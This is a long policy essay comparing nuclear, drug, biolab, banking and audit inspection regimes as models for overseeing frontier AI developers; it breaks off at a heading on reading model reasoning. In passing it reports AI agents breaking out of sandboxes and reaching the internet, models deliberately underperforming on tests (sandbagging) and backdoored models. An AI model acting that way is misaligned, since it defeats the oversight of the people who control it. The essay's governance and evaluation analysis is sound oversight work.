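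A company can also sue the United States if it loses a trade secret through an inspection, even if an international inspector leaked it. The company has to produce initial evidence that the inspection caused the leak, and then the government has to disprove the claim. This would be a good rule for AI because a developer will rarely be able to prove how a competitor learned a training method, and the government is better able to find out what its own inspectors did. It would also give officials a financial reason to be careful. But the damages for a leaked frontier model could be enormous, so Congress would probably want to cap them.

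### What doesn't carry over to AI

Stealing uranium leaves less behind, so inspectors can learn a lot by weighing it. But a thief can copy model weights without changing the original. An inspector who found the weights on the right server, with the seals intact, still couldn't rule out a second copy elsewhere. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, much as they weigh uranium, but this would show only how much computing a company was doing.

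Leaks of weights are also worse. Someone who steals a centrifuge design needs years, factories and a supply of uranium to use it, while someone who steals weights can use them as soon as they have rented enough computers. The IAEA's record is therefore only moderately reassuring about weights, even if officials examine them on a secure machine. It is more reassuring about logs and incident reports, which are closer to the accounts that nuclear inspectors have handled for half a century. Most of the questions that Casar and the senators asked OpenAI were about logs and incident reports.

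Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether material is missing, and chemical inspectors whether certain substances are present. Covers and red and green lights work well for questions like these. Managed access would also suit a question like "Did an agent reach the internet without permission in May?" It would suit "Is this model safe?" less well, because an inspector trying to answer that would keep needing to see things the company would rather keep covered.

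The biggest difference from nuclear plants is that AI developers don't need a licence. Even if Congress copied the nuclear inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, word for word, there would be no licence to revoke when a developer refused an inspection, so enforcement would depend on the size of the penalty. At $25,000 a day, the chemical weapons law's civil penalty would come to about $9 million for a year of refusing, which OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay.

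## Laboratories and drug plants: penalties for refusing an inspector

A large drug company could afford a penalty of $25,000 a day as easily as OpenAI could. Yet American drug makers routinely let inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into plants whose processes competitors would like to copy, usually without an appointment. In fiscal year 1988, the FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections of all kinds and sought a warrant in only twelve cases. Companies probably cooperate because the FDA has so much influence over whether they can sell their products.

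### What an FDA inspector may see

The 1938 law that first gave the FDA power to enter factories let inspectors in after "obtaining permission" from the owner, but another section made it a crime to refuse them. The president of an apple-processing company in Yakima, Washington, refused, and a court convicted and fined him. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with him in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), reasoning that it is unfair to require someone's consent and then punish them for withholding it. Congress removed the permission requirement the next year.

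An AI law could repeat the mistake. The July FRONTIER bill lets a developer set security rules for visitors. A developer that turned away a verifier for breaking those rules could argue, much as the apple company's president did, that the law gave it the right to do so.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 374*, an inspector now needs only credentials and a written notice to enter at a reasonable time. Congress extended the right to see records to prescription drug plants in 1962 and to makers of non-prescription drugs in 1997. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to demand a drug maker's records before a visit or instead of one, at the company's expense. A 2022 amendment specified that inspectors checking studies behind a drug application can use the computer systems that hold the data.

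The law also keeps some things out of inspectors' reach. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalents at an AI company.

| At a drug plant | What the FDA may see | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and unfinished materials | All that is relevant | Servers, checkpoints, unreleased models |
| Records and processes | Whatever bears on a breach of the law | Logs, internal evaluations, safety procedures |
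| Research data | Mostly data on new drugs that companies must report anyway | Experiments with training methods |
| Personnel data | Only the qualifications of technical staff | Staff complaints and disciplinary files |
| Financial and pricing data | Nothing | Budgets, perhaps including the division of computing power |

These exclusions would suit an AI law less well than drug laws. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI for internal complaints about safeguards, which a company might call personnel data. METR never got to check Anthropic's split between safety work and capabilities work, which Anthropic could call financial data. Congress would need to state that inspectors can examine both. It could copy unchanged the rule that makes it a crime for an FDA employee to reveal a trade secret learned on an inspection.

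### When refusal makes a drug illegal

"Adulterated" originally described drugs that were filthy, impure or badly made. Since 2012, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 351* has also applied the term to any drug from a factory whose owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Selling such a drug across state lines is illegal even if the drug is pure, and the refusal is a separate offence under the U.S. Code. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

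The rule covers everything the factory makes, so a company can't accept the penalty on one product to protect another. It also covers partial cooperation. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) lists tactics that the agency has seen or expects to see. A company might leave the inspector in a conference room, send its staff home and say that the plant isn't running, redact records unreasonably, or hand over a spreadsheet after deleting columns or disabling searches. The agency accepts reasonable explanations, such as needing time to translate records or requiring visitors to put on sterile clothing first.

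The list is non-binding guidance, but an AI regulator could easily adapt most of it. One obvious offence to add would be supplying logs in a form that cannot be searched.

In December 2015, an FDA inspector visited the Takasago plant of Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients. *FDA Warns Japanese Company for Impeding Inspection* (Mezher, 2016) reports that a manager told employees to stand shoulder to shoulder to block the way to parts of the laboratory. The company also refused to hand over copies of records and stopped the inspector from taking photographs.

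The FDA put Nippon on an import alert, which lets officials hold a company's products at the border without examining them. In September 2016 it sent a warning letter that cited only the company's refusal. Walsh and Dormer (2016), in *Say Cheese! FDA Issues Warning Letter Based Solely on Company’s “Refusal*, pointed out that the FDA had previously cited refusals only alongside other violations. The FDA closed the case the following March, when the company appeared to have fixed the problem (*Nippon Fine Chemical Co., LTD*, 2017).

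The penalty made Nippon comply, but the import alert came on 8 August, almost eight months after the inspection, according to Friedman's *Nippon Fine Chemical Co Receives Import Alert and Warning Letter* (2016). The FDA can move faster when it asks for records. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a company that ignored a request in October 2024, then denied supplying the product in question, then ignored another message. The FDA blocked all its drugs 15 weeks after the first request. In fiscal year 2025 the agency sent 22 warning letters over such remote requests, according to Outsourced Pharma (2026).

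The FDA has to do more to act against an American plant, because it can't stop the plant's goods at a border. If the company ignores its letters, the FDA generally has to ask a court to seize the drugs or order the company to stop. But it only has to show the judge that the company obstructed an inspection, not that the drugs are dangerous.

Companies were already admitting inspectors in 1988, so the 2012 rule doesn't fully explain why they comply. Refusal was already a crime, and a company that wants approval for its next drug has good reason not to quarrel with the agency that grants it. AI developers have no such continuing need for a regulator's goodwill, so a rule copied from the drug laws would have to rely more on its own penalties.

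### Surprise visits abroad

The FDA doesn't usually warn American drug plants about routine inspections, but for years it told most foreign plants in advance. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists some practical reasons, including visas, travel and site access. In 2022 Congress ordered a trial of more unannounced visits abroad. In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand them, building on a pilot in India and China, and told its inspectors to stop accepting lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. Although foreign companies had often had weeks to prepare, inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as in the United States.

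That comparison doesn't prove that surprise inspections work, because the foreign plants may have been worse. But there seems to be little reason to give worse plants a longer warning. Between fiscal year 2025 and August 2026, the unannounced share of inspections rose from 47 to 87 percent at the agency's India office and from 19 to 61 percent at its China office, according to FDA (2026). Having staff who already live in the country presumably helped, and an American AI regulator would want an office in San Francisco for the same reason.

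Inspectors are scarce here too. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reported that the FDA had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and planned to hire 45 more. The agency's food inspections fell when staff left, even though the law hadn't changed. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that, outside the pandemic, inspections of foreign food plants had fallen to their lowest level since 2011. An AI inspectorate could be much smaller because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to visit, but it would be just as exposed to budget cuts.

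### A model that can't be sold

Congress could write a similar rule for AI in one sentence, barring a developer from selling access to its models while it delays, denies or limits an inspection. A rich developer could pay the fines in the July FRONTIER bill and go on refusing, but under this rule it would lose those sales for as long as it refused.

The ban should cover all the developer's models, as the drug rule covers everything from the factory. A ban on selling only the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face would have been an empty threat, unlike a ban on selling ChatGPT. The rule would also make the developer the side that needs a quick court ruling, because it would have stopped selling. In the detention centre cases, members of Congress had to wait outside while their lawyers argued.

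Officials might never dare to ban an AI product that many customers depend on, and a company that knows this has less to fear from the penalty. ChatGPT's customers include hospitals, schools and government departments, which would be furious to lose it because of a dispute over logs. The FDA faced a similar problem in 2023, when it banned imports from an Indian plant owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals. Inspectors there had found shredded records and some that an employee had doused with acid, but the FDA exempted several cancer drugs from the ban because American hospitals were already short of them.

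Congress could make the threat more believable by imposing the penalty in steps. A developer that refused an inspector could immediately lose the right to release new models, then the right to sign up new customers, and only after some weeks the right to serve existing ones. Rivals would overtake it during the first step, so it might admit the inspector before reaching the last.

A penalty this heavy also requires a safe way to challenge demands. Otherwise, no developer would risk contesting even an unlawful one, and officials could get almost anything they asked for. A developer with a genuine legal objection could hand the disputed records to a court under seal and go on selling until the judge ruled.

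Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to deal with. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them off the market, though a ban could still stop the developer from selling its own service or publishing the next version.

### Companies with nothing to sell

The bigger gap concerns models that stay inside the company. The drug laws have the same gap, which Congress left on purpose. The FDA's right of entry covers factories that make products for interstate commerce, and its broad right to records doesn't apply to people who make drugs "solely for use in research, teaching, or chemical analysis and not for sale". That exemption makes sense for a university chemist with a few grams of a compound that no patient will take, but much less for an AI agent, which can do damage outside the company while its developer is still testing it.

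A ban on all of a developer's sales would close most of this gap, because nearly every frontier developer sells something. It wouldn't affect a company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, started with a plan to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. A company that does sell models might also accept a year without customers to keep inspectors away from its internal model, if that model was doing most of its research and putting it far ahead of competitors.

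Some drug companies have made that sort of choice. In 2018 a Chinese testing laboratory told the FDA in writing that it was refusing an inspection, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. More than a dozen other companies in China were already on the import alert for refusing. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* shows that refusals continue. The import ban protected American patients from those companies' products, but it didn't get an inspector inside. Keeping an AI model off the market isn't enough protection if the model could break into computers without being released.

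### Registering before you may possess

Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins face a rule that doesn't depend on sales. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the federal select agent programme, which covers anthrax, the Ebola virus, ricin and dozens of other agents. Congress gave the programme its present form in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people.

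A laboratory must register before it can possess a listed agent, and must renew its registration at least every three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Officials can inspect without notice and copy any relevant records. If they suspend the registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents and lock them up, and it can appeal only afterwards. Possessing a listed agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

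The CDC has suspended work at powerful institutions. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a laboratory chamber. The university didn't report it until the following year, after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for the university's records. The CDC halted all the university's work with select agents in June 2007, and the university later paid $1 million. In 2019 the CDC stopped similar work at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, because of problems with how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. Full operations resumed the next spring.

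The Texas case also shows that inspectors who can visit without notice may still not hear about every accident. The Sunshine Project could request records because Texas A&M is a public university, but no public records law covers Anthropic or OpenAI.

Congress could require AI developers to register before starting a training run above a certain size. This would cover prototypes that nobody plans to sell, which the MONITOR Act's approval for release would not. A developer that refused an inspector would lose its registration. It could keep its weights, as a suspended laboratory keeps its vials, but it couldn't run the model or continue training it. Idle chips are extremely expensive, so few developers would refuse for long.

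Officials would find this harder to enforce than the germ rules. A laboratory either has anthrax or it doesn't, but a developer could split up a training run or improve an existing model with too little computing power to cross the threshold. To check that a suspended developer wasn't running its model, officials would need the access to its servers that it had already refused. The regulator also has to know that a developer exists, and even the FDA struggles with this. Hagstrom and Mizell (2026), in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*, reported a proposed rule to close a loophole that keeps some foreign makers of drug materials hidden from the agency.

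Registration also gives officials a way to stop a company's research, which is a worry after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Congress could reduce the danger by making registration automatic. A developer could start training the day it filed a form, and officials could suspend its registration only for obstructing an inspection or for another reason listed in the law. They would have to defend the suspension before a judge within days. Automatic registration would also answer much of the complaint that licensing favours large companies, because newcomers wouldn't have to wait for permission.

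### Photographs from the air

A regulator that is refused entry can sometimes inspect a site from outside. In 1978 Dow Chemical refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make a second visit to the power plants in its 2,000-acre complex in Midland, Michigan. The EPA could have applied for a warrant, but instead it hired a commercial photographer to photograph the site from the air, from as low as 1,200 feet, with a standard map-making camera, and Dow sued when it found out.

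In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA hadn't needed a warrant to take aerial photographs of a Dow plant, because taking them was not a search under the Constitution. It also held that a regulator doesn't need a specific law to use methods of observation that are commonly available to the public. Dow objected that a competitor who took the same pictures would have broken trade secret law, but the majority answered that such laws don't define what counts as a search. It warned, however, that using highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant.

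Anyone can now buy satellite pictures, so an American regulator could probably use them to watch data centres without new powers. They would show a new building or extra cooling equipment, which might help to find a developer that had trained a large model without registering. A regulator could also search the public internet for traces of stray agents, as the researchers who found the German wiki did. Neither method would reveal much about a model that stayed inside its sandbox. An AI developer's logs are never on view, unlike much of Dow's equipment, which the company had left in the open because roofing it over would have cost too much.

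## Banks and financial firms: permanent supervision and its limits

An inspector can learn little about a bank, or an AI developer, from the outside. A bank's risks lie in its contracts, ledgers and computer models, and American law gives bank examiners wider access to these than almost any other inspector has to a private business. At the largest banks, examiners use that access all year round. They have still missed some disasters and failed to prevent others that they saw coming.

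### What a bank examiner may see

The Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury Department, supervises banks with national charters. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* lets the Comptroller's examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and question its officers under oath. They don't have to suspect a breach of the law first. Unlike the drug laws, the section doesn't exempt budgets or personnel files. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has similar powers over the companies that own banks.

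The section also stops a bank from hiding activities in another company in its group. If that company refuses an examination, the Comptroller can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day, and the bank risks forfeiting its rights as a bank. An AI law would need a rule like this, because a developer could otherwise move its servers or its riskiest research into an affiliate that the law didn't cover.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes what supervisors do at the biggest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important banking groups. Large banks send in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet managers regularly and sometimes study one subject in depth. The Comptroller usually stations staff permanently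 in banks' offices. British regulators usually don't, because supervisors can do nearly all of this work remotely.

Supervisors also run "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. A similar examination of AI developers would have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic chose to search its own test runs for break-ins but no American official could order the other frontier developers to do the same.

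### Findings, ratings and orders

A bank supervisor, unlike an enforcement lawyer, can object to something unwise without showing that the bank broke a law. The supervisor usually does so in a private letter listing "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank normally agrees to fix them, and nobody goes to court. Supervisors also rate each bank, and a poor rating can stop it from expanding. If the bank is slow, the agency can ask its directors to sign a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding. The next steps are public orders, fines and the removal of executives.

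This would suit AI, where much of what worries people isn't illegal. According to Casar, OpenAI decided to go on testing after two security alerts. A prosecutor might have found nothing to charge in that decision, but a supervisor could have told the company to pause until somebody had worked out what the alerts meant.

The Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked national banks for lending data to check for racial discrimination. The Court held that he couldn't demand a bank's records on his own authority, because federal law reserves such oversight to federal supervisors, but that he could sue a bank for breaking state law. Congress could divide the work on AI in the same way, which might help settle its debate over whether to override state laws. But this would be a serious loss for the states, since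 the 42 that subpoenaed OpenAI in June would have had to file a lawsuit first.

### Secret reports and privileged papers

Banks are fairly open with supervisors partly because supervisors keep what they learn confidential. Examination reports, ratings and findings are "confidential supervisory information", which legally belongs to the agency, so a bank can't publish its own rating. Under 18 USC 1906, an examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers commits a crime.

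The bargain also covers legal advice. In most American courts, a company that shows the government its lawyers' confidential advice can no longer withhold it from others, including people suing the company, as the law firm K&L Gates explains. Congress made an exception for banks in 2006. Under *12 USC 1828*, giving information to a bank supervisor doesn't affect the bank's right to withhold it from everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* says the purpose is to spare banks a choice between disclosure and privilege. Regulators say they can even compel banks to hand over privileged papers, which Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms dispute in *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*.

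OpenAI has a similar problem, since the states and the Federal Trade Commission are already demanding its documents. If its lawyers investigated the German wiki, giving their report to CAISI could mean giving it to everyone who sues the company. A clause like the banks' would remove that excuse for withholding the report, and it would do little harm to the people suing, who probably wouldn't have seen the report anyway.

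Confidentiality could also improve internal evaluations. A developer that expected a bad result to go to a supervisor, and not to a newspaper, would have less reason to avoid the test, run it through its lawyers, or describe the result vaguely.

But secrecy protects the supervisor as much as the bank. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, didn't know how many faults the Federal Reserve had found there until the bank had collapsed in March 2023 and the papers in the Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* became public.

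Banking law limits the secrecy of supervision in two ways that an AI law could copy. The Comptroller can publish an examination report if the bank hasn't acted on the recommendations within 120 days, but must give the bank 90 days' notice first. And when a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must review the supervisors' work, as the Federal Reserve OIG (2023) did for Silicon Valley Bank. A similar review after a serious AI incident would examine the inspectors as well as the developer.

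### What constant access finds

The best evidence that supervision matters comes from savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states. In 1983 the agency that supervised them moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the office's supervisory staff quit rather than move. The rules stayed the same. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings banks in the region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed.

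The Comptroller had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on complex credit bets. A Senate investigation found that the bank had stopped sending some routine reports on the unit early that year. The examiners didn't ask for them until newspapers had written about the trades. An inspector stationed at OpenAI in May could easily have made the same mistake of reading what the company sent without noticing what was missing.

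The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, did worse with Bernard Madoff. It examined or investigated his firm five times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Its staff questioned Madoff and read his records, but never checked with an outside clearing house whether his trades had taken place. AI inspectors should compare a developer's logs with records that the developer doesn't control, such as those of a cloud provider, a site like GitHub, or the German wiki, which anyone could read.

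### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors found much of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator then closed it.

According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen of them had been open for at least 16 months, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

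| Date | What supervisors told the bank | What they did about its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity (whether it could pay out cash), including its stress tests and emergency funding plan | Still rated its liquidity satisfactory in August 2022 |
| 31 May 2022 | Three urgent findings, on its board, risk management and internal audit | Downgraded its management in August 2022, the first downgrade in at least five years |
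| 15 November 2022 | One finding, on its modelling of interest rate risk | Planned a downgrade, but the bank failed first |

The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and management switched to less demanding assumptions. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Lack of access doesn't explain the delay.

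Some of the reasons for waiting would apply equally to AI. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the team supervising it grew from about 8 people to 20 only after the bank crossed the threshold for stricter supervision. The new team inherited good ratings, and in November 2021 staff wondered whether it was reasonable to downgrade a bank they had rated satisfactory in July. According to the Federal Reserve, they also felt pressure from Washington to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

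Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, draws a different lesson. The bank had 31 open findings, and in *Modernizing financial regulation* she concludes that "more findings do not equal better supervision". She has a point, since more than a dozen of them concerned information technology and data security and only one concerned interest rates. But the nine findings of November 2021 and May 2022 were about liquidity and management, the problems that brought the bank down.

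An independent review of SVB's failure, commissioned by the Federal Reserve, reported its first conclusions in September 2026. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, it blamed a culture of risk aversion among supervisors and said that deregulation had not contributed, whereas the 2023 review had put part of the blame on looser rules. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that the preliminary report assesses three earlier government reviews, so it shouldn't count as much new evidence. Bowman accepts that supervisors had enough information. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports her saying that they had known about the bank's main weaknesses for at least nine months before it failed.

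Congress had tried to prevent this sort of delay with a 1991 law that requires regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital figures looked healthy until the last days, so the law never required regulators to restrict it. An AI law would do better to tie the deadline to the inspectors' own findings. If a developer hadn't fixed an urgent problem within, say, 30 days of the finding, the regulator would have to issue an order or explain to Congress why it hadn't issued one.

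### Inspectors who change sides

Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to see things its way. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concluded in 2012 that Goldman Sachs had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding and then dismissed her. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, in which some of her colleagues sounded anxious not to upset Goldman.

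The KPMG case was much worse. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress took the inspection of auditors away from the accounting profession and gave it to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit under the SEC that it created in 2002. PCAOB inspectors check a sample of each big firm's audits, and the firm isn't supposed to know in advance which ones.

KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. One of his new superiors told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet later received newer lists of the audits chosen for inspection, which came from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. Partners secretly reworked some of those audits before the inspectors came.

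The leak ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. KPMG dismissed those involved and later paid the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating by its staff on training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior partner of fraud. A judge later threw out the convictions because an appeals court had held in another case that a government agency's confidential plans aren't property under the fraud laws. An AI access law should therefore make it a specific crime to tell a developer what inspectors plan to look at. The temptation to leak would be greater than in the KPMG case, since an AI company can offer an inspector far more money than an accounting firm can.

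### China's auditors

The PCAOB also has to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade, saying that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted to inventing about $300 million in sales.

That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Twenty months later, in August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which audits to inspect, see the complete papers and interview staff. Inspectors had view-only access to some personal data, a form of managed access. That autumn the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they found serious deficiencies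 in seven of the eight audits they checked. In December the PCAOB declared that it had complete access, and Congress shortened the three years to two.

The threat worked because it fell on companies that needed American investors and had influence in Beijing. But two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The companies whose papers the Chinese government most wanted to protect were able to leave, and an AI developer with nothing to sell could do the same.

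The trading ban is still available in 2026. The PCAOB reassesses its access every year, so China would risk the ban if it began refusing access again. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the final law left that out.

### Fewer supervisors

American bank supervision is shrinking. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. It also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The Fed's Bowman then began a review of outstanding findings to turn the less important ones into non-binding observations (JD Supra, *Regulatory Realignment*, 2026). In October 2026 she announced that five regions, each under one leader, would take over supervision and that the size threshold for tougher standards would rise (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils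 major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

Putting one person in charge of each region is a sensible response to the slow consensus-building before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Raising the thresholds is harder to justify. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of the bank by at least three years. The bank's supervisors were already stretched. Between 2016 and 2022 American banks' assets grew by 37 percent, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff fell by 3 percent.

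Independent funding would help an AI inspectorate but wouldn't be enough. Bank fees cover the Comptroller's costs, and the Federal Reserve doesn't depend on Congress for its budget either. The Fed still cut its supervisory staff because its leaders wanted a smaller operation.

### Bank-style supervision for AI

Several scholars want to apply this model to AI. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills (2025) defines supervision as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. He would allow it only where no other kind of regulation would work, because giving officials so much discretion is risky. He thinks frontier AI qualifies because fixed rules go out of date quickly and a supervisor could learn about a company's internal models before the public did.

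His shorter *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests that Congress could make this binding by forbidding certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could start by spreading good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. As with the registration of germ laboratories, a developer that refused supervisors access would lose the right to continue those activities.

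Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This suits supervision because an examiner responsible for a company can follow it from one model to the next.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors could become too lenient with the industry, particularly when it pays so much better than the government. His remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before they can work for one they supervised, and appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so supervisors would soon run out of new companies to move to. Few engineers would take a job that barred them from the industry for years, so the ban would need to come with generous pay.

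Private supervision might solve the pay problem. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed versions of the idea. In Thomas's version, every frontier developer would have to join. Independent members would outnumber the industry's on the board, and a levy on computing providers would fund engineers' salaries of about $1 million a year. The staff would audit training as well as finished models, and models for internal use would have to pass safety tests too.

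That is a better design than letting each developer hire its own verifier. But Thomas relies on independent board members to prevent capture, and the PCAOB's board was independent of the accounting firms when KPMG obtained its inspection plans. Anyone designing an AI regulator this way should worry as much about its junior staff as about its board.

The hardest objection is that supervisors can use their discretion in secret. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, privately wrote to a number of banks asking them to pause their cryptocurrency business. The public saw the letters only after the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took the agency to court. An AI supervisor could pressure a developer in the same way, for example over a model's politics, and a developer that depended on the supervisor's goodwill might not dare to complain.

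The US government already exerts this kind of pressure without a supervision law. Thomas writes that after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations. A law could require supervisors to put every request in writing, send copies to both parties on a congressional committee, and publish the requests after a few years, once the secrets in them were out of date.

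## How deep an AI inspector's access would have to go

A supervisor who has to put every request in writing needs to know what to ask for. At an AI developer, that depends on which of the company's claims the supervisor wants to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the people and safeguards that control it. The claims are that training gave the model no incentive for subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model tried it while working inside the company, and that somebody would notice a model reasoning about it.

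An inspector who can only question a finished model can check the claim about tests, but imperfectly. To check the other claims, the inspector needs training records, logs of internal use and access to the model's reasoning.

Depth is only one part of an inspector's access. In their January taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous abilities, Charnock and colleagues also consider how much the developer tells testers about the model and how long they have with it. Ample access in one respect doesn't make up for too little in another. For example, a tester who has read all the training data but can only ask the model questions may still fail to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

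### Asking the model questions

Black-box access is easy for a developer to provide. Inspectors need only an account and someone to answer their emails, and the weights stay on the company's servers. If a tester gets the model to plan a cyberattack, that proves the model can do it. Finding no dangerous behavior is much weaker evidence, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For example, a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

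Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Companies were slow to act on this. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box methods on a model with private weights as of January 2026.

Evaluators have often lacked time as well. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, far more than the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

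Testers using an ordinary account also cannot easily separate what a model can do from what its developer lets it say. They therefore ask for a version without refusals, like those CAISI often receives, and for the power to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. Tests of such a version reveal little about how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Access to it also creates a greater security risk. The thief who took METR's key in March could use public models, whereas a stolen login to a version without refusals would give an attacker help with almost anything.

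### Training the model a little further

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model on extra examples, can bring out abilities that the model is hiding or that safety training has covered up without removing. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI tested this in 2025, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct answer did. The training also improved some of the models that had been doing their best, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

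Fine-tuning shows what a model could do, but because it changes the model, it doesn't show how the original would behave. It also uses the developer's computers, and the training examples that worked would help anyone trying to remove the safeguards from a similar model.

At this middle level, often called grey-box access, testers may also see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions will probably need thousands of attempts to see it, while one with the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. But the probabilities can also be used to work out secret details of the model's design. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover an entire layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

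### Reading the model's reasoning

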